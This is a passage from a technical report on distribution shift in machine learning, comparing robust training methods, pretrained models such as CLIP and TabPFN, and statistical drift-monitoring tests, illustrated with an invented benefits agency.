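| Ball-based optimisation | The new distribution lies within the chosen distance | No group labels, but some knowledge of the size of the change |
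| Invariant risk minimisation | Some features keep the same relation to the outcome everywhere | Several environments in which the shortcuts vary |
| Augmentation | The alterations resemble future changes and preserve the outcome | Knowledge of safe alterations |
| Last-layer retraining | The network has already learned useful features | A small balanced set with group labels |

### How the methods compare with ordinary training

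Researchers have often reported that a new method beats ordinary training, but larger comparisons have then found little difference. The best-known of these comparisons is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Earlier studies had used different data sets, networks and ways of choosing the final model, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed. They compared nine methods on seven collections of images, each with several sources or styles. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched the best published results on all seven.

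Later papers list results on three of these collections. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives the figures for PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *DSP-Reg* (2026) gives those for OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects in four styles, and *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) gives those for DomainNet, which has six styles. Each figure is the average accuracy on a style left out of training. Mixup is a form of augmentation that blends pairs of cases.

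| Collection | Ordinary | Group robust | Invariant risk | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| OfficeHome | 67.6% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| DomainNet | 44.0% | 33.3% | 33.9% | 39.2% |

The PACS figures come from several earlier papers, so one-point differences may only reflect different set-ups. The 10-point gaps on DomainNet are harder to explain that way. They arise partly because group robust optimisation's guarantee covers only new mixes of the training styles, not an unseen style. Invariant risk minimisation has to infer which relations are stable from only a few styles.

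WILDS, published in 2021, used ten data sets with changes that occur in practice, such as new hospitals and new locations for wildlife cameras. According to Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, WILDS showed that existing methods were poorly equipped for such changes. TableShift made a similar comparison for tabular data in 2023. In its voting task, for example, developers train a model on survey respondents outside the southern United States and test it on 23,103 southerners. According to Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, TableShift found that conventional models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on new data. It also found that changes in how often the outcome occurs were a main factor in the drop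 in performance. Both findings suggest that an agency should first build a good conventional model and check the outcome's base rates.

Real changes often happen together, and Jeon and colleagues tested models on such combinations. They trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods, on 168 pairs of training and test data. Most pairs came from image collections in which they could control three kinds of change: a misleading correlation, a rare type of image becoming common, and a type of image absent from training. They also used three of the WILDS data sets. The figures below are average accuracies. "Pretrained" networks had already learned from a large general image collection.

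| Training method | Controlled, untrained network | Controlled, pretrained | Real changes, untrained network | Real changes, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group robust | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| Invariant risk | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| Automatic augmentation | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation works best overall. It did much better than ordinary training in three of the four settings, but slightly worse with real changes and a network that started untrained. Combined changes were usually harder than single ones. A misleading correlation was the hardest of the three kinds of change, and adding other changes to it made almost no difference. This suggests that an agency should look for such shortcuts first, although the evidence comes from images.

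Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on recordings that combine signals such as video, sound and vibration. They describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal, but their results are more favourable. Three of the eight special methods had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons that used several training sources. One of them, MOOSA, gained between 1 and 8 percentage points, with the largest gain in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). But the ranking changed from task to task, and a method that came first on kitchen videos with sound was worse than ordinary training on the motors. MOOSA also trains the network to predict one signal from another, which has no obvious equivalent for application forms.

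A comparison can remain uncertain even after many runs. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 384 runs on four image collections. The method it tested did worse than ordinary training on all four, by 0.8 to 3.0 points, yet the main statistical test gave a p-value of 0.125 before correction. With four collections, a two-sided exact test of this kind cannot give a lower value, however many runs are done on each, because four results all point the same way by chance with probability $2/2^4$.

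The comparison by Tan and colleagues is closest to the agency's problem with its office code. They trained text classifiers on records from two sources. In training, the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test they reversed this. The figures show accuracy in the worst group:

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
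| Ordinary | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Group robust | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Invariant risk | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Last-layer retraining | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| Repeating cases from small groups | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding cases from large groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The two simplest methods did best. They balance the data before training so that the source no longer predicts the outcome. The invented agency can do the same by discarding faulty files from the office that ran the campaign, as it did to build its balanced test set. This discards much of the data when a factor has many values, because the rarest combination limits how much is left. Tan and colleagues warn of this problem for rare illnesses and medicines, and it would also apply to hundreds of occupations.

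### Whether benchmarks hide real gains

Defenders of the special methods object that researchers often choose the final model in ways that favour ordinary training. If the invented agency picks the model with the lowest error on held-out cases from the training distribution, it will choose A (6.5%) over B (8.4%). A method could reliably produce B and still appear useless, because the selection step would reject B every time. Jeon and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both chose models using data from the training sources.

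Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply that a method without a rule for choosing the final model is incomplete. An agency must also choose a final model, without data from the future. It can choose the model with the lowest error in the worst group, which would be B in this case. Tan and colleagues chose models this way and still found only small gains from most special methods, so model choice cannot be the only reason the gains are small. Worst-group figures are also noisy. With 200 self-employed test cases for each model, the 8-point difference between A and B has a margin of error of about 7 points.

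The test data can also hide differences between methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that DomainBed's rules could let information about the test data leak into training and did not settle how to treat pretrained networks, which may already have seen similar images. Some tests have also become too easy. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ordinary training with features from a strong pretrained network reached 98.59% on PACS, which left at most 1.41 points for any other method to gain. Using information about the style did not change the 98.59% figure.

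The choice of training environments can matter more than the method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a test with coloured digits in which colour indicates the right class in the training environments and the wrong one in the test environment. Adding another training environment where colour is helpful left the worst result far below the typical one. Adding one where colour is misleading made the gap much smaller. Depending on which set of environments it used, a benchmark would make either every method look bad or the problem look nearly solved.

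These objections weaken the claim that special methods never work, but they do not give an agency a reason to prefer a particular method before testing it on its own data.

### When the special methods help

According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, methods that use groups or environments tend to help when the shortcut is simple and its relation to the outcome changes a lot. This is the case for the coloured digits and for Waterbirds, an image collection in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The changes between image styles in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features, which gives the methods less information to use.

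The gains can be very large, but they vary between datasets. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that a robust method raised accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, a collection of portraits, but by only 6.6% on coloured digits. The method used a small number of new inputs without outcomes, so its developers knew something about the change. An agency could collect such inputs during a silent run.

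The invented agency's choice depends on the change it expects. If the self-employed share may rise by an unknown amount, group robust optimisation or simple rebalancing is worth trying, and separate models for the two groups may be better still. If offices are going to merge, the agency can delete the office code or balance the training data across offices. In each case, it should also train a well-tuned ordinary model and compare it with the chosen method, using the tests and error limits it set beforehand.

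None of these methods prepares a model for the new rule on business expenses if all the training cases predate it, because the rule changes the relation between the form and the outcome in a way that no past group or environment shows. A ball of distributions might be large enough to include the change, but it would include many others too, and protecting against all of them would reduce the model's accuracy. The agency would do better to ask caseworkers to rejudge a sample of old applications under the new rule and train the model on their answers.

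## Whether large pretrained models reduce the problem

Developers can start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large and varied collection of data, rather than train a model only on their own cases. They hope that fewer inputs will be new to a pretrained model.

If a kind of input makes up a share $p$ of the training data, a set of $n$ examples contains about $np$ examples of it. A scene that occurs once in a million photographs would appear about once in ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset with about 1.2 million training photographs, but about 400 times in a dataset of 400 million. If $p$ is zero, a larger $n$ does not help, and developers have to collect data from more varied sources.

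This argument is about inputs only. More cases from before a rule change do not prepare a model for the new rule.

### CLIP and the shifted versions of ImageNet

The best-known early evidence came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each possible class, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

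ImageNetV2, one of several new test sets researchers had built for ImageNet models, repeats the original collection procedure with small differences. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, while CLIP models lost 6. Years of work on special training methods had brought no comparable gain.

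To allow for the usual link between accuracy on old and new data, Fang and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy on new data expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on old data. For example, if ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet reach 63% on ImageNetV2 and a CLIP model with 75% reaches 69%, the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

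CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways that might have caused its gain in robustness. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the text that Flickr users had originally attached to 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with class labels. Both kinds were roughly as robust as ordinary ImageNet models of similar accuracy, so the captions gave no extra robustness. In another experiment, they took a more varied set of 15 million photographs and used the captions only to look up class labels. Ordinary classification training on this set produced models as robust as those trained with CLIP's method.

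Miller and colleagues had found that changing the size of the training set only moves models along the line, so size was an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the variety of the training images. Captions helped indirectly by letting developers use varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question. Scale is one reason for caution, since the best model that Fang and colleagues trained on captioned ImageNet photographs reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and CLIP's training set was over 800 times as large. Their experiments make variety the most likely explanation, but none repeated CLIP's training with only one factor changed at a time.

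### How fine-tuning can undo the gain

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained network, meaning they continue training it on a narrower task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of doing this on ten image datasets whose test images differ from the training images.

| What the developers train | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
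|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 83% | 66% |
| All layers | 85% | 59% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | about 86% | about 69% |

A small invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose the agency wants a score that rises by 2 points for each unit of employment income $x_1$ and each unit of business income $x_2$. The network calculates

$$v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2),$$

where pretraining has set $b_1=b_2=1$ and $v$ is the output layer. The agency fine-tunes only on employees without business income, so $x_2$ is always zero.

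Training only the output layer brings $v$ to 2, which is also right for business income. If all the parameters are trained and $v$ starts at zero, both $v$ and $b_1$ grow until their product is 2, at about $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$. But $b_2$ stays at 1, because no training case has any business income. The score is then correct for employees but 38% too low for business income. Training the output layer first avoids this, because no error is left to correct by the time the other parameters may change.

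Some error usually remains in real networks, but Kumar and colleagues found that training the output layer first changed the internal features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. On large shifts, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the output-layer method even when stopped early. Full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were poor or the new data closely resembled the old.

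Developers can also average the parameters of a fine-tuned network with those of the network before fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

In the example, averaging the output-layer version and the fully trained version equally gives $v=1.62$, $b_1=1.30$ and $b_2=1$. The score is 19% too low for business income instead of 38%, but 6% too high for employment income. Averaging looks unnecessary here only because the pretrained features were already perfect. When full fine-tuning improves accuracy on familiar cases, the average is a compromise between accuracy on familiar cases and accuracy on shifted ones, and the developers need shifted test cases to choose $\alpha$.

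### Pretrained models for tables

Pretrained models for tables, the usual format in profiling, have improved quickly. The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Developers pretrain such a model on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it labelled past cases $D$ together with a new case $x$, and it makes a prediction without further training. It approximates

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta,$$

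which averages the predictions of many possible rules $\theta$ and gives more weight to rules that fit the past cases.

In each artificial table, the past and new cases come from the same source. Pretraining therefore prepares the model for many different relations between inputs and outcomes, but not for a relation that changes between past and new cases. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested TabPFN v2.5 and a similar model, TabICL v2, and found large differences between data sets. Accuracy fell by 15.6 points in predicting heart disease at new hospitals and by 3.1 points in predicting income in other US states, but rose by 9.4 points on an older set of census records. They also tested a version of TabPFN pretrained on artificial data that change over time, but all seven shifts that had caused a serious loss still did so.

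Loza and colleagues tested nine pretrained models, including TabPFN v3, on records of credit, voting and lead levels in children. They report losses of between 0.003 and 0.060 in the area under the curve and conclude that the models have no inherent robustness advantage. They didn't test conventional models for comparison, so the evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The familiar test set for credit had only 278 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.06.

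Kim and colleagues make a direct comparison with XGBoost, a conventional model. The table shows worst-group accuracy on their income data from three US states.

| Tested in | Trained in | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Massachusetts | Arizona | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| Michigan | Michigan | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| Michigan | Massachusetts | 71.9% | 72.0% |
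| Arizona | Arizona | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Arizona | Michigan | 59.1% | 59.0% |

The choice of states mattered far more than the choice of model. Across the three moves, TabPFN-3 averaged 64.2%, while XGBoost and the newer TabPFN-3.5 both averaged 64.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed TabPFN-3's results, so it did not cause the large losses that Kumar and colleagues saw with images. The group-robust method that Kim and colleagues adapted to these models raised TabPFN-3's average to 68.3% and TabPFN-3.5's to 71.5%.

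A broader comparison, *Beyond IID* (2026), covers 142 data sets. Some of its tests use later cases, and others use groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. On half of the data sets, pretrained models were significantly better than all others, and on another 20% at least one matched the best conventional model. They tended to do less well against conventional models when there were more than 100,000 training rows or when the test used new groups. They also did worse on later cases, but mostly because those data sets were larger. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs or helped develop the models, so they had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

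TabPFN-3.5, released on 14 September 2026, has since overtaken the models in that study, ranking first overall on the same benchmark in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Tuned conventional neural networks still led on new groups, later cases and large tables, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on new groups and later cases in tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs, which makes the model, reported these results itself, and for some data sets with new groups it gave its models the group identifier, which the original benchmark removes. The rankings also compare models only with each other, so a model can come first in a new hospital and still be much less accurate there than in the old ones.

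### Language and multimodal models

A language model might help in another way, because its training data covers more than the agency's own cases. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this idea in *INCONVENIENT*. From 200 data sets, they selected about 15,500 training samples in which an input's relation to the outcome is stronger or weaker than in the original population, or reversed. They tested models on the original population. A model trained only on the sample cannot detect the distortion, but a language model might have already learned the usual relation in pretraining. They kept only samples that caused a substantial loss in performance, so the benchmark does not measure how often real samples are this misleading.

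General knowledge can also make a prediction worse. Suppose a language model's general knowledge suggests that 10% of a certain kind of application contain a mistake, and that this counts as much as 300 checked cases. The invented agency checks 100 such applications and finds 40 mistakes. The combined estimate is

$$\frac{300\times 10\%+100\times 40\%}{400}=17.5\%.$$

The general knowledge corrects most of the agency's error if caseworkers had picked out the most suspicious applications and the true rate is 15%. But the same calculation gives a badly wrong answer if the sample was random and the new expenses rule has raised the true rate to 40%.

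The second case is likely when a rule changes after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data end. Unlike a conventional model, a large pretrained model can use the text of the new rule, so the agency can include it with each application. The agency should still check the model's answers on the old applications that caseworkers rejudged.

Broad data also has gaps in language coverage. Fang and colleagues collected captions in 127 languages, but about 90% were in English. A language with one caption in every 10,000 would have had only about 46. An agency that receives applications in a less common language needs to test the model separately in that language, because good results in English are weak evidence that it will work well in other languages.

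High test scores for robot control models can be misleading. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 such models, many of which take images and written instructions as input. Under normal conditions, they completed 64% to 98% of their tasks. When the researchers changed conditions during a task, for instance by moving an object, success fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Rewording the instructions did much less harm. For example, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a model from 2025, fell only from 97% to 95% when the researchers reworded them before a task. But in earlier trials, high-scoring models had made almost the same movements when the instructions were meaningless, so some of the apparent robustness to rewording may have come from ignoring the instructions.

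### Unknown training data and changing models

Suppliers of large language models rarely disclose their full training data, so a deployer often cannot tell whether an input is new to the model. The theoretical bound on error under shift is then of little use, because estimating two of its terms requires samples from the training distribution. Test results are also harder to interpret, because a model trained on web pages may have seen the answers. One well-known set of American census records, for example, has been public since 1996. Confidential case files make a better test, provided nobody has already sent them to the supplier.

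Published descriptions can disagree about what data a model was pretrained on. Loza and colleagues group the TabPFN models with those pretrained on real data, whereas Kim and colleagues describe TabPFN as pretrained on synthetic data. This uncertainty matters less for an agency using TabPFN than for one using a language model, because the agency supplies TabPFN with the relevant past cases and can compare new applicants with them.

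Another risk with hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers, is that the supplier may replace or adjust the model while the agency's applicants stay the same. Comparing old and new inputs would not detect this, because only the model has changed. Overall accuracy may not reveal the change either. If two versions each misjudge 6.5% of applications but make different mistakes, they can disagree on up to 13%, so an update could change the result for as many as 1,300 of 10,000 applicants.

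New versions of a pretrained model can follow quickly. Prior Labs released both TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 in 2026. A deployer can download the main TabPFN-3.5 model and keep using that copy. But Prior Labs offers the most accurate variant, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, through its online service, so users depend on the company to keep the version they use available.

An agency can protect itself with a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. It can also resubmit the same confidential test cases at regular intervals. Some models give slightly different answers each time, so the agency first needs to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

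### Whether scale solves the problem or moves it

People who expect scale to solve most of the problem can point to CLIP, which lost half as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as ordinary models did, and to the rapid progress of TabPFN. If training data keep getting more varied, a growing share of the inputs a deployed model receives will resemble something in its training data.

Sceptics reply that the remaining failures will be rarer and harder to find. Suppose 10% of applications are unfamiliar, and a model misclassifies 30% of those and 5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 7.5%. If broader training reduces the unfamiliar share to 1%, but the remaining cases are the most unusual and the model misclassifies 60% of them, the overall error rate falls to about 5.6%. This is an improvement for most applicants, but a random test set of 2,000 would contain only about 20 of the unusual cases,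 too few to measure their error rate to within 20 percentage points. The agency could release the better model without noticing its high error rate on this small group.

Concept shift is a stronger objection because it affects familiar inputs too. The results for models moved between US states fit this objection. Pretraining brought no advantage over XGBoost there, and Liu and colleagues had found that a changed relation between inputs and outcomes caused most of the large performance losses between places. Nguyen and colleagues built a warning system for pretrained tabular models that needs no outcomes for new cases, but they state that it does not cover concept shift.

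Pretraining may still make it easier to adapt to concept shift. Soon after a rule changes, an agency has few cases checked under the new rule, and *Beyond IID* found that pretrained tabular models were strongest on small data sets, including those with 100 to 1,000 training rows. The invented agency would still have to check new applications, but it could give such a model a few hundred of them and use it sooner than a conventional model that needs thousands.

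## Monitoring inputs and errors after release

A few hundred newly checked applications can help an agency adapt its model to a new rule, but someone first has to notice that the model needs adapting. Ordinary software often stops with an error when it receives the wrong type of input. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently instead. After the rule on business expenses changes, a model trained under the old rule will keep producing scores that look normal.

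### From quick checks to measured error

Comparing a model's predictions with true outcomes gives the best evidence about its error, but outcomes arrive late. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that in credit scoring, a customer usually counts as in default after missing three payments in a 12-month cycle. A lender that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5% has to wait a year to see whether about five default. Even then, anywhere from one to nine defaults would be consistent with the prediction.

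*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2022) treats continuous monitoring as a standard stage of running a model. In practice, monitoring is a sequence of checks, from quick ones that reveal little about the model's error to slow ones that measure it.

| Check | When the invented agency can run it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | As each application arrives | An empty field or an unknown category | Valid entries from a new kind of applicant |
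| Comparison of inputs | Every week or month | More self-employed applicants | The new expenses rule |
| Comparison of predictions | Every week or month | A jump in the number of flags | New errors that leave the number of flags unchanged |
| Estimated error | Every week or month | A harder mix of applicants | The new expenses rule |
| Measured error | Months later, after full checks | Any rise in error, given enough cases | Errors in cases that nobody checked |

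Data checks confirm that each record has the expected fields, units and categories and that its values are plausible. Bayram and Ahmed note that people usually do not anticipate how real data become corrupted, so a list of checks written before release will be incomplete.

Some faulty inputs also pass every data check. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats customers with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high-risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to everybody's record. Each record is valid and nobody has become less likely to repay, but many people now look riskier. Comparing old and new inputs would show a large change, but not whether the customers had changed or only the meaning of the field, so an analyst would still have to find the cause.

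### Comparing one field at a time

Banks commonly use the population stability index to compare inputs. An analyst divides a field into $k$ groups and calculates

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $q_j$ is the share of group $j$ in the training data and $p_j$ its share now. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 a small one and a higher value a substantial one.

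When the invented agency's mix of employees and self-employed applicants moves from 90/10 to 60/40, the index is

$$(0.4-0.1)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}+(0.6-0.9)\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx 0.42+0.12=0.54.$$

This is more than twice the usual alarm level of 0.25. If the mix of applicants changes gradually, the index passes that level when about 29% of them are self-employed. By then the model's error has risen from 6.5% to 9.4%.

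If the mix stays at 90/10 but the new expenses rule raises the error for self-employed applicants to 35% and the overall error to 8%, the index stays at zero, because its formula contains no outcomes. Any other comparison of inputs would also show no change. Du Pisanie and colleagues mention a real example of this problem in models that predict which customers in arrears will pay. Inflation or higher interest rates can reduce customers' ability to pay while their recorded attributes, and therefore the index, stay the same.

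The customary levels also do not depend on the number of cases. If the agency compares 200 new applicants across 20 equally common occupations, the index will exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time even when nothing has changed. The index becomes infinite if even one applicant falls into a category absent from the training data, such as income from delivery apps.

du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain, the overlap of the two distributions. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. For the agency this gives 0.6 + 0.1, so the old and new populations overlap by 70%. A bank can also track the largest relative change in any group and set a stricter limit for models that put more money at risk.

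The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits a single numerical field, such as income. For every value $v$, the analyst compares the share of old applicants at or below $v$ with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap:

$$D=\max_v\,|F_{\text{old}}(v)-F_{\text{new}}(v)|.$$

With 2,000 old and 500 new applications, chance alone produces a gap of more than 6.8 percentage points in 5% of comparisons. If 30% of past applicants earned less than 1,500 euros a month and 40% of new ones do, the 10-point gap triggers an alarm. The test works without sorting incomes into groups, but only for values with a meaningful order. For a field such as the way people apply (online, by phone or in person), analysts usually use a chi-squared test, which compares observed with expected counts.

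The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite weakness to the index, because with enough data it detects changes too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which most analysts would treat as strong evidence of change, while the stability index is only 0.0001. Banks often score more than 10,000 new customers a month, and some rescore millions of existing ones, so a bank that relied on p-values alone would constantly be investigating trivial changes.

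### Comparing whole records

The distribution of each input field can stay the same while the combinations of values change. Suppose half of all applicants are self-employed, and half of all applicants live in a city. In the old data, the self-employed are spread evenly between city and countryside, but in the new data they all live in the city and all employees live in the countryside. Each field still splits 50/50, so tests on single fields don't detect the change.

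A classifier two-sample test can find such a change. In the version by Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, an analyst:

1. takes equal numbers of old and new records and labels each one "old" or "new";
2. shuffles them and sets some aside for testing;
3. trains a classifier on the rest to predict the label;
4. measures its accuracy on the records set aside;
5. calculates how likely that accuracy would be if the two populations were the same.

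If the old and new records come from the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart can only guess, and its accuracy on $n$ test records is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and variance $1/(4n)$. In the city and countryside example, a good classifier reaches 75% accuracy because half of the old records have combinations that no longer occur.

The number of test records determines how small a difference the test can find. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, the probability of an alarm at significance level $\alpha$ is about

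$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt n-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the agency's move from 90/10 to 60/40, the best classifier labels every self-employed applicant "new" and every employee "old", and is right 65% of the time. At the 5% level, the probability of an alarm is about 60% with 40 test records and 92% with 100.

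Unlike a stability index, the classifier test also helps an analyst find what changed, because the analyst can inspect which fields the classifier used and which applications it rated most likely to be new. The main disadvantage, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), is that the records used for training cannot also be used for testing, which makes the method unsuitable for small data sets. The invented agency might therefore use the stability index for its grouped fields every month, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for income, and the classifier test once a quarter, when it has enough new records.

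### Comparing predictions

The model's own output can also summarise a record. Rabanser and colleagues compared this approach with others by altering two standard collections of small images in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating pictures or removing many images of one class. The table shows how often each of three methods detected the change. Two test single values, either the raw pixels or the model's predicted probabilities, and the third is a classifier test.

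| New images | Predicted probabilities | Raw pixels | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

Tests on the predicted probabilities, which an organisation already has, worked best at every sample size. But those image models produced ten probabilities for each picture, whereas the invented agency's model produces one score, which carries less information. The size of the change mattered more than the method. With 100 new images, tests on the predicted probabilities detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. Removing images of one class, which is close to label shift, was especially hard to detect. The detection rate was 7% with 200 images and 70% with 10,000.

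Rabanser and colleagues wrote that nobody had established best practice for detecting shift in high-dimensional data, and Tamang and colleagues repeated this in 2025. Part of the difficulty is that the benchmark changes are artificial. The real jump in Epic sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, from 9% to 21% of patients, gives a stability index of 0.12, which is conventionally considered small. A hospital would do better to set a limit based on how many alerts its staff can handle.

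Averages can also hide changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a case in which one attribute moves customers towards lower risk scores while another moves them towards higher ones. The average predicted risk stays about the same, so an analyst who looks only at that average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

### False alarms and continuous checking

An agency that runs many tests will get many false alarms. If it tests 50 independent fields at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one alarm is

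$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the agency treats a field as changed only if its p-value is below 0.1%. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the fields are correlated. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. With 2,000 old and 500 new applications, the gap between income distributions that triggers a Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm grows from 6.8 to 9.7 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues expected this to be a serious problem, but corrected tests on single values did about as well as tests on all values together.

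Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as adding fields does. Twelve monthly tests on fresh data, each at the 5% level, produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years in which nothing changes. The agency can divide its 5% among the twelve months. If monitoring has no end date, it can give the first test half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on, but the tenth test then has a level of only 0.005% and will miss almost every change.

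Sequential tests solve this problem by accumulating evidence in a way that allows checking the results at any time. One kind works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the agency fully checks randomly chosen self-employed applicants and wants to know whether the model's error for them has risen from 20% to 35%. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 each time the model is wrong and by 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81, each time it is right. While the error is 20%, these factors average exactly 1, so the score does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the agency looks. If the error has risen to 35%, the score reaches 20 after a little over 50 checks on average.

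A rise in error is much harder to detect across all applicants than among the self-employed. The same test needs nearly 1,800 randomly chosen applicants to detect a rise in the overall error from 6.5% to 8%, even though the same new rule causes both increases. A random sample of about 500 applicants already contains 50 self-employed people, so the agency should analyse the groups separately.

The score also depends on all earlier checks. After 100 checks at the old error rate, it will typically have fallen to about 0.005, and the agency would need about 90 extra checks to bring it back to 1. The agency can restart the score at 1 on the day a new law takes effect, but each restart adds another 5% risk of a false alarm.

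### Estimating the error without outcomes

Because outcomes arrive late and are expensive to collect, researchers have tried to estimate a model's error from its confidence in its predictions. The simplest method is to average the confidence, so an average of 90% on new cases gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. This works if confidence matches accuracy, but models often stay confident on unfamiliar data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that when radar echoes change, detectors may assign high confidence to wrong classifications, and the average then overstates their accuracy.

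Average thresholded confidence, from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, requires only that the model be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Let $s(x)$ measure the confidence for case $x$. The analyst chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of past cases below it equals the known error on past cases,

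$$\Pr_P[s(x)<t]=\varepsilon_P(h),$$

and then estimates the new error as the share of new cases below the same threshold, $\Pr_Q[s(x)<t]$. In the invented agency, 6.5% of held-out past cases might have a confidence below 0.62. If 11% of this month's applications fall below 0.62, the estimated error is 11%.

Garg and colleagues tested the estimates on images and text. The table shows how many percentage points the estimated accuracy was off by, on average, after they adjusted the models' probabilities using past data.

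| New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, collected again or redrawn by artists | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

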